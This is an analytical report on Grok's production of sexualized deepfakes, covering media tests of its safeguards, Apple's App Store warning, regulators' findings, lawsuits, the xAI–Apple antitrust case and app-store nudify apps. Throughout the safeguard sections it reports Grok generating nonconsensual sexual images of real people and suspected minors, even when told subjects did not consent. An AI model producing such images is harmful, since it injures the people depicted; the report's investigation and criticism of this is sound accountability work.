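Reuters measured how often Grok made an abusive picture when someone asked for one. That rate could stay the same while the number of pictures on X fell sharply, because fewer people were asking or because they kept the results to themselves. NBC could see only what people posted, and WIRED only what they shared by link. Grok keeps its creations private by default.

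The share of sexual material among WIRED's links can't be generalized to all Grok users, because people who share links publicly may differ from those who don't, and nothing suggests that WIRED drew its links at random. The fall in the number of images on X between January and April is well supported, because NBC and the researchers who spoke to WIRED both described it. It is less certain whether Grok itself became much harder to misuse after January. Testing that would require sending the same requests to the same product every month, and the closest anyone has come is Reuters' two rounds of requests, less than two weeks apart.

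None of the three organizations is reported to have tested the iPhone app specifically. Reuters distinguished between the Grok chatbot and the public reply bot, but it is unclear from the coverage whether its reporters used the app, the website or the Grok tab in X. WIRED's links led to the website, which xAI runs as one service with the app. They are therefore good evidence about the model and filters behind the app, but don't prove that an iPhone user could have made the same files. NBC's posts were visible in the X app, which Apple had also approved.

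The Reuters test is probably the best evidence on Apple's decision, since its reporters made requests within days of the approval. WIRED's findings are more relevant to whether the improvement lasted. If someone made that material in the app after January, it would plainly have broken Apple's ban on pornography.

### xAI's account of its safeguards

xAI gave its most detailed account of what it had changed to Canada's privacy commissioner, who investigated it together with X Corp., the company that runs X. The account appears in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published on 11 June. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.

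The companies said they had learned of the problem on 28 December and immediately begun searching X for offending posts. They said xAI stopped the reply bot from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people on 8 January. On 14 January, xAI applied the same measures to the Grok tab in X and to Grok's app and website, for both paying and free users.

X had told the public less than this, and only on 14 January. If xAI did restrict the reply bot on 8 January, that helps explain why AI Forensics found so few people in minimal attire among the bot's images by 13–14 January. X could then also have shown Apple a stricter bot before the public announcement, so Apple's threat to remove Grok may date from before 14 January.

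The measures seem less likely to have worked in the app from 14 January. Reuters got its 45 images between 14 and 16 January, and reporters were still making nudes with the app and website on 15 January. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine material showing people it suspected were minors. xAI may have introduced the measures gradually, or the measures may have blocked only some kinds of requests.

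The commissioner also says that X's "Edit image" button sent users to Grok's website, which was still free at the time. That is probably why people without a subscription could keep editing photos from X after the reply bot's paywall took effect.

xAI and X offered few numbers to support their account. In March, X Corp. told the commissioner that the changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that it was unclear what total the company had halved. X had also removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from Canadian users, but that figure depends on people noticing the images and reporting them.

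xAI supplied no figures at all on how well the safeguards worked in Grok's app and website. When the commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes people had made there, xAI said it had no reliable way of counting them. It presumably couldn't have given Apple a dependable count in January either. Apple would have had to judge Grok's improvement mainly from its own tests and from xAI's description of the changes.

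By June, xAI said it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at recognizing images of minors. It was also testing a system that would take more account of a request's context. In the app and on the website, it had stopped free users from making images and videos in the Imagine tab and limited what they could make in the chat tab. These limits had the same weakness as the paywall X had put on the reply bot in January, because they didn't apply to paying users.

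xAI has also given itself a harder filtering problem than a company that bans all nudity. IBTimes UK quotes Musk as saying that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". To apply that rule, a filter has to decide whether the person in a picture is real and whether she is an adult. A stricter company can refuse without answering either question, although it will also refuse some requests that harm nobody.

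In November, the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, issued a longer public defense. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes it as saying that it screens every prompt, checks every output and designs its protections to refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". Like X's April statement, this promise covers only explicit images. Most of the images that Reuters obtained and NBC found probably weren't explicit. WIRED's material is much harder to reconcile with the promise, unless people made that material before xAI tightened the filters.

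The company also said that people who misused Grok were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may describe some of the users NBC and WIRED found, but it doesn't fit the Reuters test well, because reporters told Grok that the subjects didn't consent and still got most of the pictures they asked for.

### What regulators have decided

The Canadian commissioner formally found that both companies had broken the law. The companies dispute the finding, which covers the Grok app that Apple had threatened to remove, as well as the Grok website and X.

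The commissioner reasoned that a deepfake of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even though what it shows is false. Sexualized pictures are sensitive, and people who post an ordinary photo don't expect anyone to sexualize it, so xAI and X needed express consent from the person shown. The companies admitted they had no process for obtaining it. They argued that users were responsible because users typed the requests. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

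Canadian law also limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner accepted that xAI and X had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that would make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The companies could have built in stronger safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. In its own privacy assessment, xAI had rated the occasional generation of such images a "low" risk. It had also seen no need to assess the reply bot separately, because it considered the bot just another way to reach the same service. The commissioner disagreed because the bot published its pictures to everyone who could see the thread.

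The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring for sexual deepfakes, but refused the suspension, so the commissioner considered the complaint unresolved. He relied on written submissions and public information, and doesn't report testing Grok himself. He found that the companies hadn't proved their safeguards worked, not that the safeguards were still failing in June.

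Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, took a much stricter view than Apple. Apple accepted substantial improvement in January, while Dufresne wanted evidence that the changes worked before the image generator stayed online. He couldn't compel the companies behind Grok to suspend the generator, though Apple could at least have refused to distribute the app. Dufresne said the case showed why privacy law should include fines and the power to issue orders.

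Ofcom, Britain's regulator, is investigating whether X protected people from illegal content on the social network. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site in serious cases. But MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the investigation doesn't include xAI, and that the law limits what Ofcom can do about images made with standalone chatbots.

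Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom planned to audit X and its built-in version of Grok in February and March. Ofcom's October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), gave no results from that audit. Ofcom said it was dropping the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. In early December, the investigation into illegal content was still open, and Ofcom hadn't issued a provisional decision.

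The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. By then, Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks on Grok, after X announced its January restrictions. They acted on X's promises, as Apple may have done when it approved the X app.

Since May 2026, the US federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request. State attorneys general had urged xAI in January to start honoring such requests early, according to the USVI Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*. The removal rule helps victims who find such images, but it doesn't require Grok to refuse to make them. It may not cover images like those in the Reuters test, which contained no full nudity.

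### What the lawsuits allege

Several people have sued over the images. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January over deepfakes of her. On 23 January, an unnamed woman filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI in a federal court in California, accusing it of exploiting women and girls through Grok. On 16 March, three more unnamed plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the same court. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, if the court allows it.

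Baltimore sued eight days later, asking for civil penalties and a court order under its consumer protection law (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). The city accuses the companies of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people while the chatbot made nonconsensual sexual images, including of children (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits on 23 November against SpaceX, X Corp. and related companies. They also used consumer protection laws, so much of their argument concerns what the companies told customers. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the state accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexualized images without consent. A state can therefore use the companies' public promises as evidence,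 alongside the images.

Virginia's suit bears more directly on the app that Apple approved. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, the state alleges that X misled people in January about its restrictions because they could still make such images with Grok's app and website. Reporters' tests that month support the claim that people could still make them. It is less clear whether X's statement was misleading, because it described limits on X and didn't claim that they applied to the separate app.

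Virginia also says that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote Grok, and that their published instructions for the model included "assume good intent". Oregon alleges that the companies neither tested Grok adequately for misuse before release nor arranged independent evaluations. If the states can prove that xAI knowingly left out protections its rivals used, their case will be much stronger than if they show only that its filters failed. The Canadian commissioner's criticism of xAI's risk assessment supports part of the states' allegations, but he didn't find that xAI had left out safeguards to attract users.

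Oregon treats a rise in child abuse reports as evidence against Grok's safeguards, but the figures need some caution. Silverman reports that xAI and X sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearinghouse in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. These include reports from X, a large social network with much other content. The companies also say they were sweeping X for illegal images that month, which would increase reports even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

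More damagingly, the state alleges that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since 2025, because the rest lacked necessary information. If that is right, xAI's promise to notify the police about offenders was much less useful than it sounds.

Both states' complaints rely heavily on journalists' investigations, so they add little independent confirmation of those findings. The suits were less than two weeks old in early December. If they proceed, the states may be able to obtain internal documents and question employees under oath, which could show what xAI knew when it released the feature and what it changed afterwards.

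Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number of violations to be settled at trial. Oregon also wants penalties for each violation, in an amount it will specify later. Both states want the companies to give up money they made unlawfully, and both are asking for court orders against further violations, which could cover Grok's website as well as its app. SpaceX had already told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, according to IBTimes UK.

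## xAI's antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI

xAI had been suing Apple for about five months when Apple threatened to remove Grok in January 2026. Musk's companies X and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of conspiring to shut rivals out of the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. They also accused Apple of dragging out its reviews of Grok, so Apple's rejections in January could have become evidence in the case. X and xAI dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026, but a jury is due to hear their claims against OpenAI in March 2027.

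### The dispute over App Store rankings

On 10 June 2024, the day Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership, Musk threatened in a post to ban Apple devices at his companies if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating system. In a court brief, OpenAI (2026) quotes that post and the one from August 2025 in which Musk accused Apple of an antitrust violation and promised "immediate legal action".

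He now complained that Apple made it impossible for OpenAI's competitors to top the App Store's ranking of most downloaded apps. X users replied that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had briefly held the top spot earlier that year, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

DeepSeek reached the top of the download chart after Apple and OpenAI had announced their partnership, so the claim that this was "impossible" for OpenAI's rivals was wrong. A smaller bias is still possible, because a very popular app could overcome it. Apple replied that experts choose its curated lists, but this didn't address the complaint, because those lists are separate from the download chart.

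Apple's January 2026 charts are also awkward for Musk, because they listed Grok as the third most popular free app during a scandal that would have given Apple a good excuse to hide it. Apple could have changed its behavior after the lawsuit, but xAI would need evidence from before August 2025 to show that.

### What xAI alleged

X and xAI filed their 61-page *Complaint* (2025) in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August, two weeks after Musk's threat. They alleged that Apple has a monopoly in smartphones, with 65% of the market, and that OpenAI has one in generative AI chatbots, with at least 80%. They put Grok's share at no more than a few percent.

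The plaintiffs mainly objected that Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system. People could still install Grok, but they couldn't choose it for the tasks that Apple had connected to ChatGPT. The plaintiffs called this arrangement exclusive and, to argue against it, quoted an OpenAI strategy document: "Users should be able to pick their AI assistant."

xAI argued that the arrangement would keep strengthening ChatGPT. A chatbot company can use people's prompts to improve its model, and a better model attracts more users, who write more prompts. ChatGPT could draw on what xAI called billions of prompts from hundreds of millions of iPhones, while its rivals had to manage without them.

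xAI has a large source of prompts of its own, because it controls X and people there address Grok all day. Those prompts may be less useful for training than the ones people write on their phones, but xAI would have to show that. In February 2026, OpenAI complained that xAI hadn't produced a single internal document about the merits of its claims, including the claim about training data.

The smartphone part of the case depends on "super apps", which combine services such as messaging, payments, shopping and entertainment. If people could do nearly everything in one app, they could do it on a cheaper phone and would have less reason to buy an iPhone. X and xAI said that they were building such apps and that Apple helped OpenAI in order to hold them back. They also cited Apple executive Eddy Cue as worrying that AI might destroy the iPhone business.

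This is harder to believe than the argument about prompts, because Apple was helping ChatGPT grow, and ChatGPT, as the largest chatbot, was itself a strong candidate to become a super app. *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that it had used stolen trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts". Apple may not have foreseen in 2024 that OpenAI would move into hardware. xAI answered that a protected monopolist has less reason to innovate, so Apple had less to fear from OpenAI than from open competition among chatbots.

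xAI's claims about the App Store are the ones most relevant to Apple's warning. It alleged that Apple pushed competing chatbots and super apps down its rankings and delayed approval of Grok's updates, so fewer iPhone users downloaded Grok.

X and xAI sought billions of dollars in damages and a court order to stop the conduct. They sued under sections 4 and 16 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law that lets private companies seek both, with damages set at three times their losses. They said they had lost users, revenue and the chance to improve Grok, and that customers were left with fewer choices and more expensive phones.

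### How Apple and OpenAI answered

Around the start of October, Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. OpenAI called the suit part of a "lawfare" campaign by Musk, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

According to a Particle.news summary, *Judge Lets Musk’s X/xAI Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*, Apple and OpenAI denied that their deal was exclusive and said iPhone owners could still use other chatbots through apps and browsers. They also defended Apple's choice of an initial partner.

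Both sides could be partly right about exclusivity. Apple could have integrated only ChatGPT without promising OpenAI that it would never add another chatbot. iPhone owners would have had the same choice with or without such a promise, but the promise would be much stronger evidence of a conspiracy.

### The rulings and the settlement

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025. He gave little explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025), and ordered further filings. MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.’s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reported that he thought the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage when a judge can decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. His ruling let xAI continue without endorsing any of its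 claims.

The parties then fought over discovery, the stage when each side can demand documents from the other. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), dated 22 January, describes a case less than five months old with more than 135 docket entries and "countless discovery disputes". xAI wanted OpenAI's source code to help show that Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone.

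Magistrate Judge Hal Ray denied xAI's request for the code. He found that the code was irrelevant and that, even if it had been relevant, xAI should first have tried to get the information in a less intrusive way. He wrote that xAI's claim of exclusion from "integration within the Apple iOS" set the limits of relevant discovery.

Ray issued the order in the same month as Apple's warning, but he mentioned neither the warning nor Grok's sexual images. Under a strict reading of his limits, xAI would have struggled to get Apple's records about the warning, which concerned the App Store and not the ChatGPT integration. But Ray was ruling only on OpenAI's source code, and xAI would have had a reasonable argument for seeing the records because it had complained about Grok's app reviews from the beginning.

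On 2 February, OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence by using apps that automatically delete messages. It cited a sworn statement by a former xAI finance chief, who said that Musk had set their messages to disappear within a week. He left xAI in July 2025, long before the surge of sexualized images, and later joined OpenAI, which is a good reason for some caution.

X and xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, asked to drop their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026, and Pittman agreed the same day. The companies didn't disclose the terms. *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reported that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so X and SpaceXAI can't bring those claims again.

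The next day, OpenAI asked to see the agreement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Pittman first had SpaceXAI and Apple give him a copy to read in private (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). The court then ruled that OpenAI couldn't see it because it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

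That ruling makes it unlikely that the settlement contains a damaging admission about the ChatGPT deal, but it offers almost no evidence of what the settlement means for Grok's place in the App Store. Apple may or may not have promised faster reviews or a warning before any removal.

A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027. The latest account is *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), in which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 relays Reuters' reporting. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who also leads Epic Games' case against Apple's control of the App Store.

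It isn't clear whether either side raised Apple's warning or Grok's sexual images in the Texas case. The parties have marked some of their evidence confidential, so the subject could have come up without the public knowing.

### How the warning could have helped xAI

xAI had accused Apple of using app review to hold Grok back, and five months later Apple twice refused to approve a new version. xAI could have presented this as a company with a ChatGPT partnership using its control of the iPhone against ChatGPT's competitor. It wouldn't have needed to show that Apple removed Grok, because delayed updates were already part of its complaint.

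The warning also weakened Apple and OpenAI's defense that rival chatbots were still available through apps and browsers, because Apple decides which apps the App Store carries. Removing Grok would have made that defense much less convincing.

The lack of a published standard for image generators would also have helped xAI, which could have argued that Apple was making up the requirements as it went along.

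But using this evidence would have seriously hurt xAI. Apple would have responded by showing the jury what Grok had been making, and few jurors would have sympathized with a company that complained about waiting for an update while its product sexualized children. xAI would also have had to explain why it thought the rejected versions were acceptable. Lawyers for the women suing it over deepfakes, and later for Virginia and Oregon, could have used those explanations against it.

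xAI would have had trouble proving much damage too. Grok stayed in the store, and antitrust law requires harm to competition, which a short delay to one app's updates doesn't obviously cause.

### How the warning could have helped Apple

Apple could have said that it applied a published rule to a real problem. When a dominant company's conduct hurts a rival, American courts usually let the company defend it by giving a legitimate reason, and the rival can then try to prove that the reason was a pretext. Keeping sexual images of children out of an app is about as legitimate a reason as Apple could have.

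Apple's decision to keep Grok in the App Store would have been even more useful to it in the suit. Senators and advocacy groups were publicly demanding Grok's removal, which gave Apple a very good excuse to get rid of a competitor to ChatGPT if it had wanted one.

Apple also approved X while still rejecting Grok. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's theory about super apps, because X, with its messaging and many users, was the more obvious threat to the iPhone. It fits the theory about chatbots better, since Grok competes directly with ChatGPT, but X also contains Grok.

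Critics accused Apple of treating Grok more leniently than other apps. That would have made it hard for Apple to claim perfectly even enforcement, but the criticism would still have helped Apple in this lawsuit, because xAI could have gained little by proving that Apple had been too lenient with it.

Apple couldn't have relied heavily on its letter to the senators. American courts generally don't let a company use its own past statements to prove that they are true, although its opponent may use them against it. Apple would have needed the reviewers' records or testimony from the people who tested Grok.

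### What would show a pretext

Even if Grok violated Apple's rules, Apple could still have acted for a bad reason, because a company can enforce a sensible rule mainly against competitors it dislikes. A court would therefore learn more about Apple's motives by comparing its treatment of Grok and other chatbots than by looking at more of Grok's images.

| Evidence | Would suggest a pretext | Would suggest a content decision |
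|---|---|---|
| Apple's internal messages | Managers discussed protecting ChatGPT or punishing xAI for suing | Reviewers discussed the images and the guidelines |
| Tests of other chatbots | ChatGPT failed the same tests but got no warning | Apple tested rivals in the same way and they passed |
| Apple's demands | Some had nothing to do with harmful content | All of them concerned moderation |
| Review times before January | Grok's ordinary updates waited much longer than ChatGPT's | Grok's updates took about as long as ChatGPT's |

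The public evidence mostly favors Apple. As far as is known, Apple demanded only a moderation plan and better safeguards. In Reuters' tests, ChatGPT refused requests that Grok usually granted. That would have been a good reason to treat Grok differently, but it isn't known whether Apple ran similar tests.

The review times would probably be the most useful evidence for xAI's original claim. Apple reviews most submissions quickly, so repeated long delays to Grok's routine updates in 2025 would stand out. The January reviews are weak evidence because Grok was breaking the rules by then.

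Apple's internal messages could show its motives more directly, but they might be ambiguous, since an employee could have been both disgusted by the images and pleased to see a rival in trouble. A court would then have to ask whether Apple would have made the same demands of a chatbot whose owner wasn't suing it.

xAI's own messages would matter less for Apple's motives, but they could show whether its managers thought Apple's objections were fair. If xAI was still using disappearing messages in January, many of those discussions may be gone. Apple probably still has the messages that xAI exchanged with its reviewers.

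### Whether the suit made Apple cautious

The lawsuit may have made Apple more patient with xAI, but this is an inference from the timing. Apple's lawyers would have known that xAI could ask for the reviewers' messages and use any careless remark in court. That would have been a reason to give xAI several chances and carefully record each failure.

If the lawsuit affected Apple's decisions, it more likely influenced how Apple handled the violation than whether it acted at all. Apple's behavior since the settlement is inconclusive. If the lawsuit had been Grok's only protection, Apple could have acted more harshly after September, yet Grok was still in the store in early December. But xAI had changed the app by then, and the settlement might restrict what Apple can do. Any legal advice Apple received in January is probably privileged, so the best evidence may never become public.

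### What the images could mean for the case against OpenAI

The warning is of little use to xAI now that OpenAI is the only defendant. OpenAI didn't review the Grok app, and there is no public evidence that it influenced Apple's decision. xAI could still use the episode as an example of Apple's power over chatbots, but doing so would again invite questions about the sexual deepfakes Grok had made.

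OpenAI has more to gain from the images. It could argue that some people avoided Grok after January because of the scandal, which would reduce any damages xAI could claim for lost users. It could also say that Apple had good reason not to build Grok into the iPhone.

Neither argument would explain why Apple decided in June 2024, long before the surge, to start with ChatGPT. For the period after August 2025, OpenAI could point to Grok's "spicy mode", which xAI introduced the same month it sued. Pittman might still keep the images out of the trial, because judges can exclude evidence when the risk of unfairly prejudicing a jury substantially outweighs its value.

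## Apple's wider action on undressing apps and its new rules

In January 2026, while Apple was still negotiating with xAI, the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of other apps in the App Store that could undress people in photos. The group, which investigates large technology companies, published its count on 27 January, three days before Apple wrote to the senators. For the rest of the year, outsiders found more of these apps and Apple continued to remove some of them. In October, Apple changed its rules to explicitly mention nonconsensual intimate imagery.

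### What researchers found in the store

The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that met its definition of a nudify app. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. Researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list that CNBC had shared. Using only free features, they uploaded AI-made pictures of clothed women who don't exist and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on nude bodies.

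The definition was broad enough to include apps that only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing. The iPhone version of one app, WonderSnap, would not show a woman topless but would show her dancing in a bikini. Other apps allowed nudity. Bodiva, an iPhone app, stripped a woman naked when the researchers tapped a ready-made template. DreamFace, which was rated for ages nine and up on the App Store, made a video of a woman dancing topless.

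When the researchers typed "nudify" into the App Store, the first result was an advertisement for an undressing app, and the first unpaid result was Grok. That same month, Apple was pressing xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes.

The Tech Transparency Project's second report, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, examined this kind of promotion. It came out on 15 April, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a day after NBC revealed Apple's letter. Using new accounts, the researchers searched each store for seven terms and tested the first ten apps for each term, including sponsored ones. Apple's store returned 46 different apps, of which 18 (39%) could digitally undress women. Google's returned 49, of which 20 could do so.

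These percentages describe searches by people who were probably looking for such apps, so they don't measure how common the apps are across the store. They do show that the apps were easy to find. Apple's autocomplete also suggested new search terms that led to more of them.

The ads are harder to excuse because Apple sells and places all the ads in its store. In three of the seven searches, the top result was an ad for an app that could undress women. One of these apps, Movely, produced four topless versions of a woman in a white T-shirt and then asked for a subscription to download them. Apple bans ads that promote "adult-oriented themes or graphic content". It declined to comment on the report.

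### A test of the Grok iPhone app

The April report also contains the only known test of Grok's iPhone app after Apple approved it. Grok was the first result in several searches, so the Tech Transparency Project tested it on iPhone and Android. Grok blocked the researchers' attempts to remove women's clothes, and the group left it out of its count.

That is good evidence that xAI had fixed the worst problem in the app by spring, since reporters had been making nudes with it in mid-January. But the researchers describe only attempts to remove clothes, a less demanding test than Reuters's requests for provocative and humiliating poses. They also used free features, and xAI has often restricted free users more than paying ones, so a subscriber might have gotten further.

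Another iPhone app in the report, Uncensored AI – No Filter Chat, used xAI's technology and notified users that xAI might process their images. When the researchers uploaded a picture of a woman in a green sweatshirt and asked the app to show her topless, it did. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, confirmed that he was using Grok, said he'd had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened the app's moderation settings.

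If a customer could tighten those settings, xAI had apparently left some of the filtering to the companies that pay to use its model. The improvement Apple saw in January may therefore have come more from the Grok app's filters than from the model itself. Apple's rules make each developer responsible for the outside services it uses, so Apple would have had to deal with Matsushita about his app, even though the images came from xAI's model.

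### The $3.9 billion figure

On 19 October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that 135 nudify apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. In April, the group had reported $122 million in revenue for the apps it found. The total can't have grown 32-fold in six months, so the group must have counted very different apps in the two reports.

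This time the researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in each store, and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. They tried 14 search terms and tested the first 15 results for each. Some terms were general, such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which lead to some of the most popular apps in the world. According to Képernyőidő's *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026), a Hungarian article on the findings, the 135 apps included the general editors CapCut and Picsart.

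Those editors met the definition because it again covered bikinis and lingerie. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reported that Apple objected to calling some of them nudify apps. The researchers didn't say how many of the 135 could make full nudes. Apple is right about the revenue at least, because the $3.9 billion includes money from people who pay for CapCut only to edit holiday videos.

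The figure is the analytics firm AppMagic's estimate of the apps' worldwide revenue. The group gives no period for it in its key findings, but its two earlier reports used lifetime revenue, so this is probably a lifetime total.

The figure is what the apps took in, and the stores keep up to 30% of it. Sherman mistakenly wrote that Apple and Google had made the full amount themselves. Their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, much of it from ordinary photo and video editing.

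She also gave Grok as an example of the apps behind the total, but the key findings don't mention Grok, and the group had deliberately excluded it in April. The broader definition could have covered Grok if Grok put women in bikinis. There is no good reason to assume the $3.9 billion includes Grok.

In a test of Apple's parental controls, the number of undressing apps on the Apple test account fell from 61 to 24, according to EconoTimes. The researchers approved each download from a linked parent's account whenever the store rated the app as suitable for a 13-year-old, as a trusting parent might. Those ratings rely on what developers say about their own apps. FaceSwap, rated for ages four and up, produced a fully nude picture, according to Képernyőidő.

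By then, Apple had blocked five of the 14 search terms, including "nudify", which had led directly to Grok in January.

### Demands on Apple, and what it removed

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia opened inquiries with Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and X in April. He argued in *Sen. Ossoff Pressing Big Tech Over Sexual Exploitation of Children Online* that companies become "complicit in these harms" if they let others use their services to distribute or advertise nudify apps. He cited a survey in which 11% of American teenagers said they had learned that fake nudes of them were being shared. The three senators who had written to Apple in January later cited another survey, by the child safety group Thorn, in which 6% of young people said someone had targeted them this way, which would be more than one child in an average classroom.

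The coalition of 55 groups that wrote to state attorneys general in May went further than Ossoff. In their letter, which EPIC quotes, they accused the app stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic". Attorneys general can take Apple to court, whereas a senator's questions don't oblige it to do anything.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, made the most specific demand, ordering Apple on 16 July to remove eight apps and Google to remove five. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI* (2026) reports that he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" sellers of illegal deepfake pornography, because they carried the apps, handled customers' payments and kept a share of the money. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

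The senators and advocacy groups had mostly accused Apple of breaking its promises, but Chiu accused it of helping others break the law, an argument that didn't depend on Apple's own rules. He also wanted the companies to run recurring reviews so that new apps couldn't replace the ones they removed. These reviews would address App Review's weakness between submissions.

Google removed all five of its apps. Of its eight, Apple removed three, said it was closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix their apps or face removal. The eighth app is unaccounted for.

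In August, Apple removed Kromix, an app that was marketed as an "AI image styler" and let users make pornographic deepfakes of real people. *Apple pulls AI 'nudify' app promoted in Meta ads* (Mendes, 2026) relays WIRED's finding that Meta had run ads for the app, including one with a fake of a woman who closely resembled a prominent American politician. Apple said the prohibited features had been added after review. But the ads were public and promised "no restrictions", so Apple could have discovered what Kromix did by looking at them.

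| 2026 | Who identified the apps | What Apple removed |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | 28 apps by Apple's count, 27 by the researchers' |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg | 15 apps |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 3 apps |
| August | WIRED | Kromix |
| By 28 September | Tech Transparency Project | 25 apps |
| November | WIRED | 19 apps |

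These removals total at most 91 apps, because Apple let some back in and may have removed others twice. Apple removed 360 apps for sexual content in 2025, so it clearly finds some without outside help, and it may have found some of the 25 itself. The Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment on its October report about two weeks after that date, though it may have shared the apps' names earlier.

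Apple's critics have a better point about how easy the apps were to find. The researchers used the store's own search box, free accounts and simple requests. Searches like these also miss many apps. In one study, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swap apps in the two stores and tested 155, according to TechSpot. About 70% let users put a face on a nude image, and none openly advertised itself as a nudify app.

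The apps that Apple and Google removed kept working on the researchers' test phones, a limit of removal that Apple's documents describe.

### The October rules

Apple announced new rules on 16 October, three days after the researchers asked it for comment. Apple had probably started writing them earlier, since three days is very little time to write rules for the whole App Store, but the coming report may have influenced when it published them. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, reports that MacRumors suspected Apple was aiming partly at Grok. Apple's announcement doesn't name Grok or any other app.

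Apple announced three changes on its developer news page. The table compares them with the guidelines as they stood in April.

| Subject | April 2026 | October 2026, as Apple describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconsensual intimate imagery | Guideline 1.2 didn't name it, but required a filter for "objectionable material" | Guideline 1.2 names it, including AI-made images, and requires apps to "proactively prevent and remove" it |
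| Weak safeguards | Guideline 1.2 set no specific penalty | Developers who lack adequate safeguards, or don't fix violations after notice, risk removal |
| Hidden features | Guideline 2.3.1 banned them | Guideline 2.5.19 bans them and specifically covers changes after approval |
| Exploitation of children | Guideline 1.1.4 barred apps that might facilitate it | Section 5 says Apple will remove such apps and block them from other marketplaces |

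The change to guideline 1.2 matters most for Grok. The old text required a way to keep objectionable material "from being posted to the app", which suits a social network but not a chatbot that makes a picture for one user. Apple now specifically mentions images that people generate with AI tools, and says it has clarified which types of apps the guideline covers. xAI would now find it hard to argue that the guideline doesn't apply to the Grok app.

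The new text also makes consent part of the rule, which it wasn't in January.

Apple doesn't define "intimate" in its announcement. A nude image clearly qualifies, but it's unclear whether a picture of a real woman in a bikini does. Apple objected to some editing apps being called nudify apps, which suggests that it would draw the line closer to nudity. If so, the rule still wouldn't cover the most common kind of picture in the January surge.

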